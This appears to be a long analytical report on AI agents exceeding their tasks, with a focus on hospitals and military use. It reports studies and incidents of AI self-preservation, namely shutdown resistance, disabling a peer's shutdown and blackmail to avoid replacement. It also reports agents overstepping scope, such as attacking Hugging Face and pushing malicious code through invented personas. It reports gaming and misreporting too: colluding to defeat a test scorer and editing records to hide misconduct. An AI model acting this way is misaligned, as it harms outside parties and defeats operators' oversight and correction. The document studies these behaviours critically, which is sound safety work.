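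A team at Google DeepMind rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times under each set of conditions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives these results:

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A warning that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| A statement that the shutdown order outranks the maths task | 100% |
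| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one and that it will be wiped | 100% |
| Original wording, but the shutdown comes after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

A run counted as a failure unless the model immediately made the request that triggered the shutdown, so the 93% failure rate in the first row includes runs in which the model tried to hand in its answers early or save its work. A hospital might welcome either from an agent it was about to switch off. In other runs, the model tried to disable the script. With the clearer wording, o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which would matter to a hospital that took over from its agents thousands of times a year.

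Google DeepMind attributes the resistance to ambiguous instructions. The user had asked the model to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, without stating which mattered more. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after a warning, its reasoning included the need to complete the main task or keep its progress. In 89% of those failures, the reasoning also included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

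In the discussion below the post, a critic objected that this was still instrumental reasoning: the model inferred that staying on would help it finish the task, but a sufficiently explicit order outweighed that reason. Operators would then have to anticipate every unwanted instrumental goal and suppress each one with another instruction. One of the researchers replied that a reason to stay on for this task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation that training has instilled, and that the experiment gives no real evidence of such a tendency.

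The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests, since the ambiguous wording left the model a choice and the unfinished task favored staying on. A clear order of priority would stop the conduct under either explanation, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. It is evidence against a strategic goal of survival in Gemini, which accepted being wiped and accepted shutdown once its work was done. But Google DeepMind did not retest Grok 4, the model for which ambiguity is the least convincing explanation. Both teams tried to write an unambiguous order, but Google DeepMind found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than its own, which fully succeeded.

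BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, published a one-week replication of the test and of Google DeepMind's clarified instructions. Its author concluded that apparent failures of alignment sometimes have mundane causes, but did not try other ways of shutting the model down. It remained unclear whether the model would resist again if the order were still clear but the pressure to finish the task were greater.

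### Protecting another model

Tests on newer models have not settled the matter. According to Fortune (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that the risk of a model scheming to preserve itself dropped to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of its goal. Businesses' prompts almost never included such language.

Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether a model would protect a different model from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a "peer" with which it had a record of good relations in 99.7% of trials. Song, who led the work, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained nothing about the importance of completing tasks, so such instructions do not explain the result.

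Saving a peer is hard to explain as a step towards an assigned task if the peer contributes nothing to it, so this result is better evidence of an aim outside the task than anything in Palisade's test. It is still weak evidence of a strategic goal, because the researchers supplied the friendly history, and a model trained on human writing may continue a story about loyalty in the expected way. A more informative test would replace the history with a dull technical log and let the model rescue the peer only by failing its own task. If the model still protected the peer, and did so on unrelated jobs, continuing a story would be a much less plausible explanation.

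### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025, put 16 models in charge of email at invented companies. In the best-known scenario, the agent read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 96% of runs.

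*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a version of Anthropic's account to study how people respond to humanlike descriptions of AI. In that account, models from every major provider in the test showed some willingness to do harm, including corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, acts that could lead to a death. It describes this behavior as the result of deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion, and says Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

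Critics called the scenarios contrived. Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately closed off the agent's other options and placed the compromising fact close to the threat, which made blackmail an obvious next move. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on AI scheming with the ape-language experiments of the 1970s, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and read human traits into the apes.

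Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This large difference is worrying and casts some doubt on the idea that the models were only playing along, although what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

Misreading is a poor explanation here, since explicit instructions not to cause such harm reduced the conduct without ending it. When the replacement threatened the goal that Anthropic had assigned, blackmail was a means to that goal. Some models also resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement but no conflict over goals. The assigned work would have continued without them, so preserving themselves did not obviously serve it. Of the study's results, this one most strongly suggests a separate aim. However,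 a model could have learned from fiction that a machine facing replacement fights back, and the scenario gave it little else to do. The study shows that these models could reason their way to blackmail, but a hospital can't use its rates to estimate how often an agent with a normal range of options would do so.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

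The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has since deactivated the research model.

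According to The Decoder, OpenAI at first reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions. But METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets are unintentionally impossible to break into through the specified weakness. Agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. They soon worked out what data to submit, but they expected a second check on how they had obtained it, so they sought records at Hugging Face that might help them defeat that check. OpenAI had not implemented one.

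An operator who believed the first of the two accounts of motive would guard the answers more closely. That would have done little to stop agents that were trying to find out how their work would be judged. Most of those agents had already concluded that no legitimate answer existed.

Misunderstood instructions explain little of this behaviour. The instructions made clear that only the specified weakness counted, and METR reports that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was out of scope. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious. However, some agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

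An instrumental goal fits most of the conduct, since each agent was working towards a passing score. But some agents gave up their own chances of passing to help the rest. Agents near the end of their allotted run set up ways of reporting on the scorer that would work only after they had finished, when the information could no longer help them. Others ran experiments that were likely to make them fail. Many of these believed they had already disqualified themselves, and one wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another decided the risk to its own score was too high and removed its reporting device before submitting.

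The shared project of defeating the scorer therefore resembled a strategic goal in some ways. It lasted longer than any one agent's task, it conflicted with what OpenAI wanted, and it determined which jobs the agents did, since a few coordinators handed out hundreds of assignments. But nothing in METR's account shows that the agents had any aim beyond passing scores for themselves and their peers. The project looks like an instrumental goal that began as a way to complete individual tasks and then became separate from them.

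Researchers could test that interpretation by telling similar agents that their scores were final, or by giving every agent a task it could solve, and seeing whether any still worked on the scorer. METR could not question the main model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers no longer could either. The investigation's scope did not include how training had produced the conduct. METR also had to delegate much of its reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and warns that their summaries may have been too charitable. Any interpretation of the participants' reasoning is less certain than the count of how many took part.

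### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a similar problem in its own work. It had asked seven models to break into two simulated computer networks and find protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and that agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used.

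In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

According to AISI, the agent did all this to complete the task. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior," a name that suggests a wish granted by means the wisher would never have accepted.

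Poor instructions also contributed. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but it did not explain how agents could use the internet access AISI had given them to download tools. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the limits. AISI doesn't think poor instructions are the whole explanation, since agents acted the same way in some runs where they had the information they needed.

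The agent's concealment is the best evidence that it did not misread what it was allowed to do, because an agent that thought its conduct was permitted would have had no reason to disguise it. This evidence is weaker if the agent treated the maintainer as a character in an exercise, since deceiving him might then have seemed part of the challenge. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. AISI could test this by repeating the scenario, clearly identifying the maintainers as real in some runs and as simulated in others, and comparing the results.

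### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and described it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations resembling the July incident, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that 29.2% of Astra's runs included a completed, unsanctioned attack on simulated outside software. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack. Astra was therefore far worse than Sol at keeping to its limits in AISI's test, although it was far better in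 OpenAI's.

Both results may be accurate, because a model can learn to keep to a clearly marked target and still take a long indirect route through someone else's software when the direct route fails. Greater skill also raises the rate of completed attacks, since a weaker model may attempt one and not finish. Comparing attempts would separate skill from willingness better than comparing completions. Neither organisation's percentage measures how well a model stays within scope in general.

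AISI also tried the first change in the table above, rewriting the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets, whereas a clear order of priority ended the resistance in Google DeepMind's case. AISI's result makes misreading the instructions a less plausible explanation for the remaining attacks.

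Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Although a person might also read such an answer as delegating the decision, an agent seeking consent should not count a reply that it believes no person wrote. Hospitals could easily reproduce this fault by connecting an agent's requests to a messaging system that acknowledges them automatically.

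The conduct served the task in each case, so an instrumental goal is again the best explanation. The main doubt is whether the model behaved differently because it had noticed signs of a simulation. An agent might attack more freely because it expects no harm, or behave better because it expects to be judged. Transformer reports that Astra is unusually aware of being evaluated and can keep incriminating information out of its visible reasoning. That reasoning is therefore less useful for choosing between explanations than it was with earlier models.

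### Persistence against scope

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes carried on without asking the user and was less reliable than its predecessor at reporting what it had done.

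The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

This trade-off suggests how agents could exceed their tasks without acquiring a separate aim. Training that rewards an agent for getting past a broken link or an uncooperative program may also make it more willing to bypass a permission check, because both are obstacles to finishing. A hospital would want an agent that tracks down missing test results to keep going when a link or program fails. OpenAI has not established that this caused the regression, and the press accounts give no rates, so the case is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

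In a 20 September incident involving a different research model, an agent that was supposed to train without internet access reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added precautions.

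In December, AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a harder simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had switched off internet access this time, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that an error in the network's setup let the models start from a better position than AISI intended, and that nobody was defending the network.

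These tests measured skill, not whether the models stayed within their limits. They are relevant to whether agents exceed their tasks because a more skilful agent has more ways around an obstacle. An operator who relied on an agent being unable to get past a barrier would have to recheck that assumption with each new model.

### From security tests to wards and weapons

All these agents ran on general-purpose language models, and their jobs were solving maths problems, handling office email and breaking into computers. Their rates of misconduct can't be applied to a hospital. AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122, for example, comes from difficult tasks with open internet access and safety filters switched off. But the combination of circumstances in which the misconduct appeared may carry over. The agents had a result to reach, an obstacle in their way, and tools that could do more than the job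 required.

A mammogram reader and a Phalanx gun lack that combination, so these findings barely apply to them. An insulin agent that plans ahead could face a milder form of it. If a blocked tube stopped insulin from reaching the patient, keeping glucose in range would be impossible, as some of the ExploitGym tasks were. The agent should then call a nurse. If training had taught it to keep trying, it might instead keep adjusting the dose or give more weight to readings that looked acceptable. Either response could harm the patient, even though the agent couldn't attack another company from a bedside pump.

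The results apply most directly to military cyber operations, where breaking into a network is the authorised task. An armed force would probably also want the filters off, because they block that work. An agent that reached its target by corrupting widely used software, as Astra did in simulation, could damage civilian systems in countries that had no part in the conflict. Health services are also at risk, even if they run no agents themselves. Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files.

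These incidents also suggest adding to the tests the FDA has proposed for medical devices. The proposed test of whether a device stays within its task relies on users who try to divert it, but no user tried to divert the agents at OpenAI or AISI. The pressure came from the task, and in OpenAI's case also from other agents. A test for the insulin agent could therefore give it a simulated patient whose glucose it cannot control, make one forbidden action available, and record whether the agent reports failure. If the agent took the forbidden action, repeating the test with clearer instructions, and then with a forbidden action that could not improve the result, would help show why.

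## Tasks that contain strategic decisions

The agents in those incidents were pursuing goals that someone else had set, such as a passing score. Some of the work that hospitals and armed forces most want done has no definite goal until someone decides how much weight to give a delay, a risk or a death. An agent could obey every limit in its instructions and still have to make that decision or ask a person to make it.

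### Orders that explain their purpose

Armies faced this problem long before computers. Under mission command, which grew out of the nineteenth-century Prussian army, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them choose the method. US Army doctrine uses the term "commander's intent" for the purpose of an operation and the situation that should exist at its end.

Suppose a captain has orders to hold a bridge until noon so that a brigade can cross a river. At ten o'clock the captain sees the brigade crossing under fire at a ford two kilometres away, and the radio is dead. Staying at the bridge would complete the task but wouldn't help the brigade. Under mission command, the captain should go to the ford, because that serves the commander's intent of getting the brigade across.

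The commander's intent gives the purpose of a task, but not how much that purpose is worth. If the enemy is firing from a village, the captain has to weigh the brigade's losses against harm to the villagers, and the order doesn't specify how. The captain relies on law, training and perhaps years of working with the same commander. This is why the doctrine lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among the principles of mission command. Even people who are given wide freedom over means have to make some judgements about ends, and armies give that freedom to officers whose judgement they have had time to assess.

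An AI agent in the captain's place would need the same judgement. Annett and Giordano (2025) argue in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that present systems can't accurately interpret intent or assess the moral weight of consequences, so a person should evaluate what the machine carries out. They don't test this claim, and it is probably too strong about intent, since a language model that knew about the ford might well infer that the bridge no longer mattered. Weighing the village is harder, because nothing in the order determines how much it should count.

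This kind of freedom also makes misconduct harder to recognise. Like the captain, the agents that attacked Hugging Face departed from their instructions to achieve a result they prioritised. The captain's commander would approve, but an observer who didn't know the commander's priorities couldn't tell the two cases apart.

### How a ranking can settle a decision

Most military AI gives advice and has no authority to act on it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes what decision-support systems do between the sensors and the commander. Image-recognition models pick out vehicles and buildings in satellite and drone pictures, while other models search intercepted messages and social media. The system combines the results into one picture of the situation. It can then generate, evaluate and rank possible courses of action.

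The Pentagon's best-known system of this kind is Maven, which began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, describes it as software that finds targets and leaves people to decide what to do about them. The group also cites press reports that the armed forces used Claude inside Maven during the war with Iran, and that AI helped them produce targets faster.

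Suppose a targeting system finds and ranks 1,000 possible targets, and the air force can strike 100 a day. Officers check the first 100 and remove ten that turn out to be farm buildings. They haven't looked at number 400, which might be the headquarters whose loss would end the battle, so the ranking alone has determined that it won't be struck that day. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might be enough to notice a school bus, but not to consider whether the targets are ranked in the right order.

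The same thing happens with whole plans. Take the commander from the start of this report, who could cross a river tonight or wait and shell the far bank, and add a third plan, crossing upstream. The software predicts the following:

- Crossing tonight would cost 40 soldiers' lives and 2 civilians' lives, with no delay.
- Shelling first would cost 15 soldiers' lives and 20 civilians' lives, and take 3 days.
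- Crossing upstream would cost 25 soldiers' lives and 2 civilians' lives, and take 5 days.

To rank the plans, the software has to convert days and civilian deaths into a common unit, here the death of one soldier. The plan with the lowest total comes first.

| A day's delay counts as | A civilian death counts as | Tonight | Shell first | Upstream | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 soldiers | 0.5 soldiers | 41 | 31 | 36 | Shell first |
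| 2 soldiers | 1 soldier | 42 | 41 | 37 | Upstream |
| 5 soldiers | 1 soldier | 42 | 50 | 52 | Tonight |

The predictions are the same in every row, but each plan ranks first in one of them. The law of war rules out some weights, such as counting civilians as nothing, but doesn't specify exact values. A commander who approves the top plan without seeing the weights formally makes the decision, but most of it was already made by whoever set them. A language model may have no explicit weights to show, because its ranking comes from training.

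*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a design for the Brazilian armed forces. Agents would rank targets by criteria the command set beforehand, such as how critical a target is and how long the chance to strike it will last. Each recommendation would include its supporting evidence, and a person would have to approve anything that affected a weapon. Nobody has built the system, and naming the criteria is easier than weighting them. A commander who lists "civilian harm" and "speed" without saying how much each counts has still not settled the choice in the table.

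### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used wargames to test what language models do when a task doesn't specify such weights. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. In each game, the same model ran eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing each nation's actions daily from 27 options that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The games started from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested showed some escalation, often through arms races, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. Those models are now obsolete. The researchers also warned that people who came to rely on a model's advice might follow it with little thought, which would effectively leave the decisions to the model.

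*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer simulated crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action simultaneously. The action could differ from the announced intention, and the 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

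In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step, and a random accident built into the game raised it to the maximum.

The game rewarded escalation. Whichever side took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game, so a concession would usually lose ground. Civilian deaths were not part of the victory conditions. The instructions also described one leader as worried about looking weak and the other as a habitual risk-taker. These features make the 95% figure a poor guide to what the models would advise a real government.

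On the point about leaders, Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same profiles, so the profiles can't explain everything. In his most striking case, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects. Still, a test with only open-ended crises would have made GPT-5.2 look far more restrained.

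A different method produced much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and at Scale AI, a company that has built military decision tools. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

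Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they count. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices by the two players combined. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include nuclear use at least once. The rest of the gap probably reflects the scoring, the pressure of an opponent and differences between the models.

Jensen and colleagues' most useful finding for a military buyer is that models often answer the same question differently. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Answers also varied by country, with nuclear options making up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear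 doctrines, but a difference that depends on language is harder to defend. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, varied only the language of a single invented crisis, and Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

This instability is evidence against a strategic goal, which would persist from one run to the next. It suggests that the models fill a gap in their instructions differently each time. For a commander, that may be almost as bad, because the recommendation includes a judgement about what to aim for that no person made and that might have been the opposite on another run.

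Simulations can reveal such gaps with few resources and compare models under identical conditions. They can't measure how often a model would give reckless advice to a real staff that has real intelligence and can argue back. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave the same problems to human experts. Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in 2024, using a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that models could be more aggressive than the experts. The options offered also affect the answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to some arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers. Each time, they proposed conditional cooperation, which was missing from the original choice between cooperating and refusing.

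### Keeping nuclear decisions with people

The use of nuclear weapons is the clearest case of a strategic decision that governments have refused to delegate to AI. As of July 2026, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea had made some commitment to human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024, India stated it in February 2026, and the Trump administration reaffirmed the American commitment in May 2026.

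Countries' promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons differ in how much they restrict advice from AI. India promised that decisions about nuclear weapons would remain under human control, which would allow software to prepare everything up to the decision. The United States went further and promised to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions. But an officer who passed on a machine's ranking of three options would arguably meet the requirement for informing, even though the president would see only those three.

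The Arms Control Association notes that no agreed definitions or guidelines exist for using AI in nuclear operations, and that the main nuclear powers were not discussing how to enforce the principle of human control. Russia accepts human control but opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because, it argues, they lack a clear legal definition. In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, the association calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". The principle is still worth having because it rules out a machine that launches by itself, but it does little to limit a machine's influence on a president who has ten minutes to decide and a screen that highlights one option in green.

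### Predicting cost or predicting need

Hospitals make less dramatic strategic choices, such as which column of data their software learns to predict. Many American health systems use software to find patients with complicated illnesses for programmes that give them extra nurses and appointments. In a 2019 paper in Science, Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used product, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically qualified for consideration, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctors for review.

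The software predicted cost accurately without using race. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the software rated them as needing less help. Among patients at the automatic threshold, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

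This software had no aim of its own, and it did its task well. The strategic decision was to make cost the objective. The people who chose it may have seen it as a technical convenience, because insurers record costs neatly and nobody records need. Cost is a defensible target for a hospital that wants to save money, but it was the wrong one for a hospital that wanted to help its sickest patients. Testing the software's accuracy would not have shown whether the target suited the hospital's purpose.

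Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a fairly simple fix, a version that predicted health as well as cost, and it reduced their measure of bias by 84%. Doctors could already consider other information before enrolling anyone, but their choices had corrected only a small part of the disparity.

### A reward for survival

The "AI Clinician", which Komorowski and colleagues described in Nature Medicine in 2018, recommended treatment for sepsis in intensive care. The researchers divided the records of about 17,000 admissions into four-hour steps and sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states. At each step, the software could choose among 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Its objective sounds beyond dispute, since it earned 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if not. In records from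 other hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses it recommended.

Much of the later criticism concerned whether the software had found better treatment at all. Gottesman and colleagues warned in the same journal in 2019 that a study of old records can confuse the reasons for a treatment with its effects. Doctors give more drugs to patients who look worse, and the record may not show what they saw. The evidence also shrinks quickly as the number of treatment steps grows. If doctors agreed with the software half the time at each step, only about one patient in 1,000, or 17 of the original 17,000, would have received treatment that matched its policy for ten steps in a row.

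Even a perfect policy would have a gap in its objective, which scores only survival. Ignoring the small discount for time, a patient with probability *p* of surviving is worth 200*p* − 100 points. A treatment that raises *p* from 0.20 to 0.25 moves the expected score from −60 to −50, so the software recommends it. The score would be the same if the treatment meant weeks of sedation and breathing through a tube, or if the patient left hospital unable to speak.

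Now suppose the patient is 86, has advanced heart failure, and would rather be comfortable and awake with her family than have that extra chance. Designers could subtract *b* points for the burden of treatment. The software would then recommend treatment only if 200 times the gain in survival exceeded *b*, which here means if *b* were below 10. *b* might be 30 for this patient and 2 for another with identical blood tests. The record of pulse and blood pressure doesn't contain this number. Komorowski and colleagues also left out patients who had probably died after doctors withdrew treatment. This was reasonable in a study of doses, but it removed the cases where somebody had decided that survival was no longer the aim.

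In a 2024 paper in the American Journal of Bioethics, Earp and colleagues proposed that a language model trained on a person's writings could predict what treatment that person would want. This might help a family that would otherwise have to guess what an unconscious relative would want. But nobody could check the prediction with the patient in such a case, and doctors can ask a patient who is awake.

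### When the aim changes during the work

The problem grows when an agent manages an illness over months. In 2025 Palepu and colleagues at Google tested how well AMIE, a medical chatbot built on a language model, could treat patients across several visits. One part of the system talked with the patient, and another used clinical guidelines to plan treatment. Patient actors worked through 100 scenarios by text with either AMIE or one of 21 primary care doctors. Specialists rated AMIE's case management as no worse than the doctors' and its treatment plans as more precise.

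This is good evidence that a language model can revise a plan as test results arrive. But the guidelines supplied most of the goals, and the characters the actors played didn't go through the kinds of changes that alter what people want from medicine. For example, tight control of blood glucose protects a diabetic's eyes and kidneys over a decade or more, but makes dangerous lows more likely now. Guidelines therefore recommend looser targets for frail people with few years left. An insulin agent that kept a patient in the original range after she became frail would harm her while carrying out its task perfectly. It might detect the frailty from missed meals and falls, but deciding to change the target also requires weighing her later health against her present safety.

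UpDoc, the insulin software, leaves that tradeoff to the clinician, who enters the glucose targets. This works as long as the clinician revisits the targets.

### Advice or delegation

One response is to keep such systems advisory. Annett and Giordano make the best case for this, accepting that human judgement takes time but arguing that the delay lets people judge proportionality and collateral risk more carefully. Advice is also easier to reverse than action. But the commander's ranking and the cost-prediction software were both advisory, at least in part, and both would have settled questions of value before a person reviewed their output. An advisory role protects the operator's goals only if the person receiving the advice can see which goals it assumes and has time to choose others.

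The opposite response is to state the goals well enough to delegate the work. The repaired care-management software supports this approach, since a hospital can decide in advance that need matters more than cost, and that decision holds for thousands of patients. Writing a value down also exposes it to criticism, so officials may resist. Few ministers would want to publish a figure for how many soldiers a civilian is worth. If officials refuse, the software will still use some figure, but one that nobody has examined.

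Stated goals fail when the right trade-off differs from case to case or changes along the way, as it does for the 86-year-old. They also fail when the operator can't foresee the choice, as with the village by the ford, which no order written before the battle would have covered.

But an operator doesn't need exact weights for every job. Suppose the commander at the river states that a day's delay counts as five soldiers and a civilian death as at least one soldier. Crossing tonight then ranks first whatever the exact figure for civilians, and the software could settle the ranking by itself. If the commander could say only that a day counted as between two and five soldiers, crossing upstream would rank first at the low end and crossing tonight at the high end, so the software should stop and show the commander that the ranking depends on this weight. An agent could work alone as long as every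 weighting its operator accepts leads to the same action. Most insulin doses would pass that test, but the decision to keep treating the 86-year-old and a nuclear threat would not.

The test depends on the predictions as well as the weights. If a system underestimated civilian deaths in the shelling plan, a contested choice could look settled, and the system would never refer it to the commander.

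## Objectives designed to stop at the task

An agent may lower its own score by referring a contested choice to its operator. The drone in the earlier calculation had this problem because its operator held a veto. Penalising particular ways of escaping the veto helped little, because the drone could use any that the designers had missed. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) compare such penalties to fitting a cooling element in a toaster that burns the bread. They call an agent corrigible if it accepts or assists its operators' attempts to correct it or switch it off, and they look for designs that never give it a reason to resist. Several proposals try to achieve this by changing what a system maximises or how hard it tries to do so.

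### Choosing from the best few per cent

The highest-scoring action that a maximiser can find often exploits something the score leaves out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that has to win money on the stock market and has no reason to avoid causing a crash. The post announced a proposal by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for an agent called a quantilizer, which stops short of the maximum. On the definition in Carey (2019), *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, it works as follows:

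1. It starts from a trusted distribution *D*, which gives each action a probability, such as how often skilled people choose it.
2. It ranks the actions by score and keeps the best ones, up to a total probability of *q*.
3. It picks one of these at random, giving action *a* a probability of at most *D*(*a*)/*q*.

No action can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under *D*. If the trusted actions cause an average harm of *k* that the score ignores, the quantilizer's average harm is at most *k*/*q*.

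Suppose a hospital has 10,000 overnight insulin plans written by experienced nurses, each scored by how long the patient's glucose should stay in range. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer keeps the best 100 plans and picks one at random. One of the 10,000 relies on a faulty sensor that always shows a perfect reading. A maximiser would choose that plan every time, while the quantilizer would choose it one time in 100, which is still 100 times as often as the nurses did. If 100 of the plans relied on faulty sensors, they could fill the top 1%, and the quantilizer would do no better than the maximiser. So *q* has to be well above the frequency of dangerous actions in the trusted distribution. Raising *q* reduces performance, and at *q* = 1 the quantilizer just copies the nurses.

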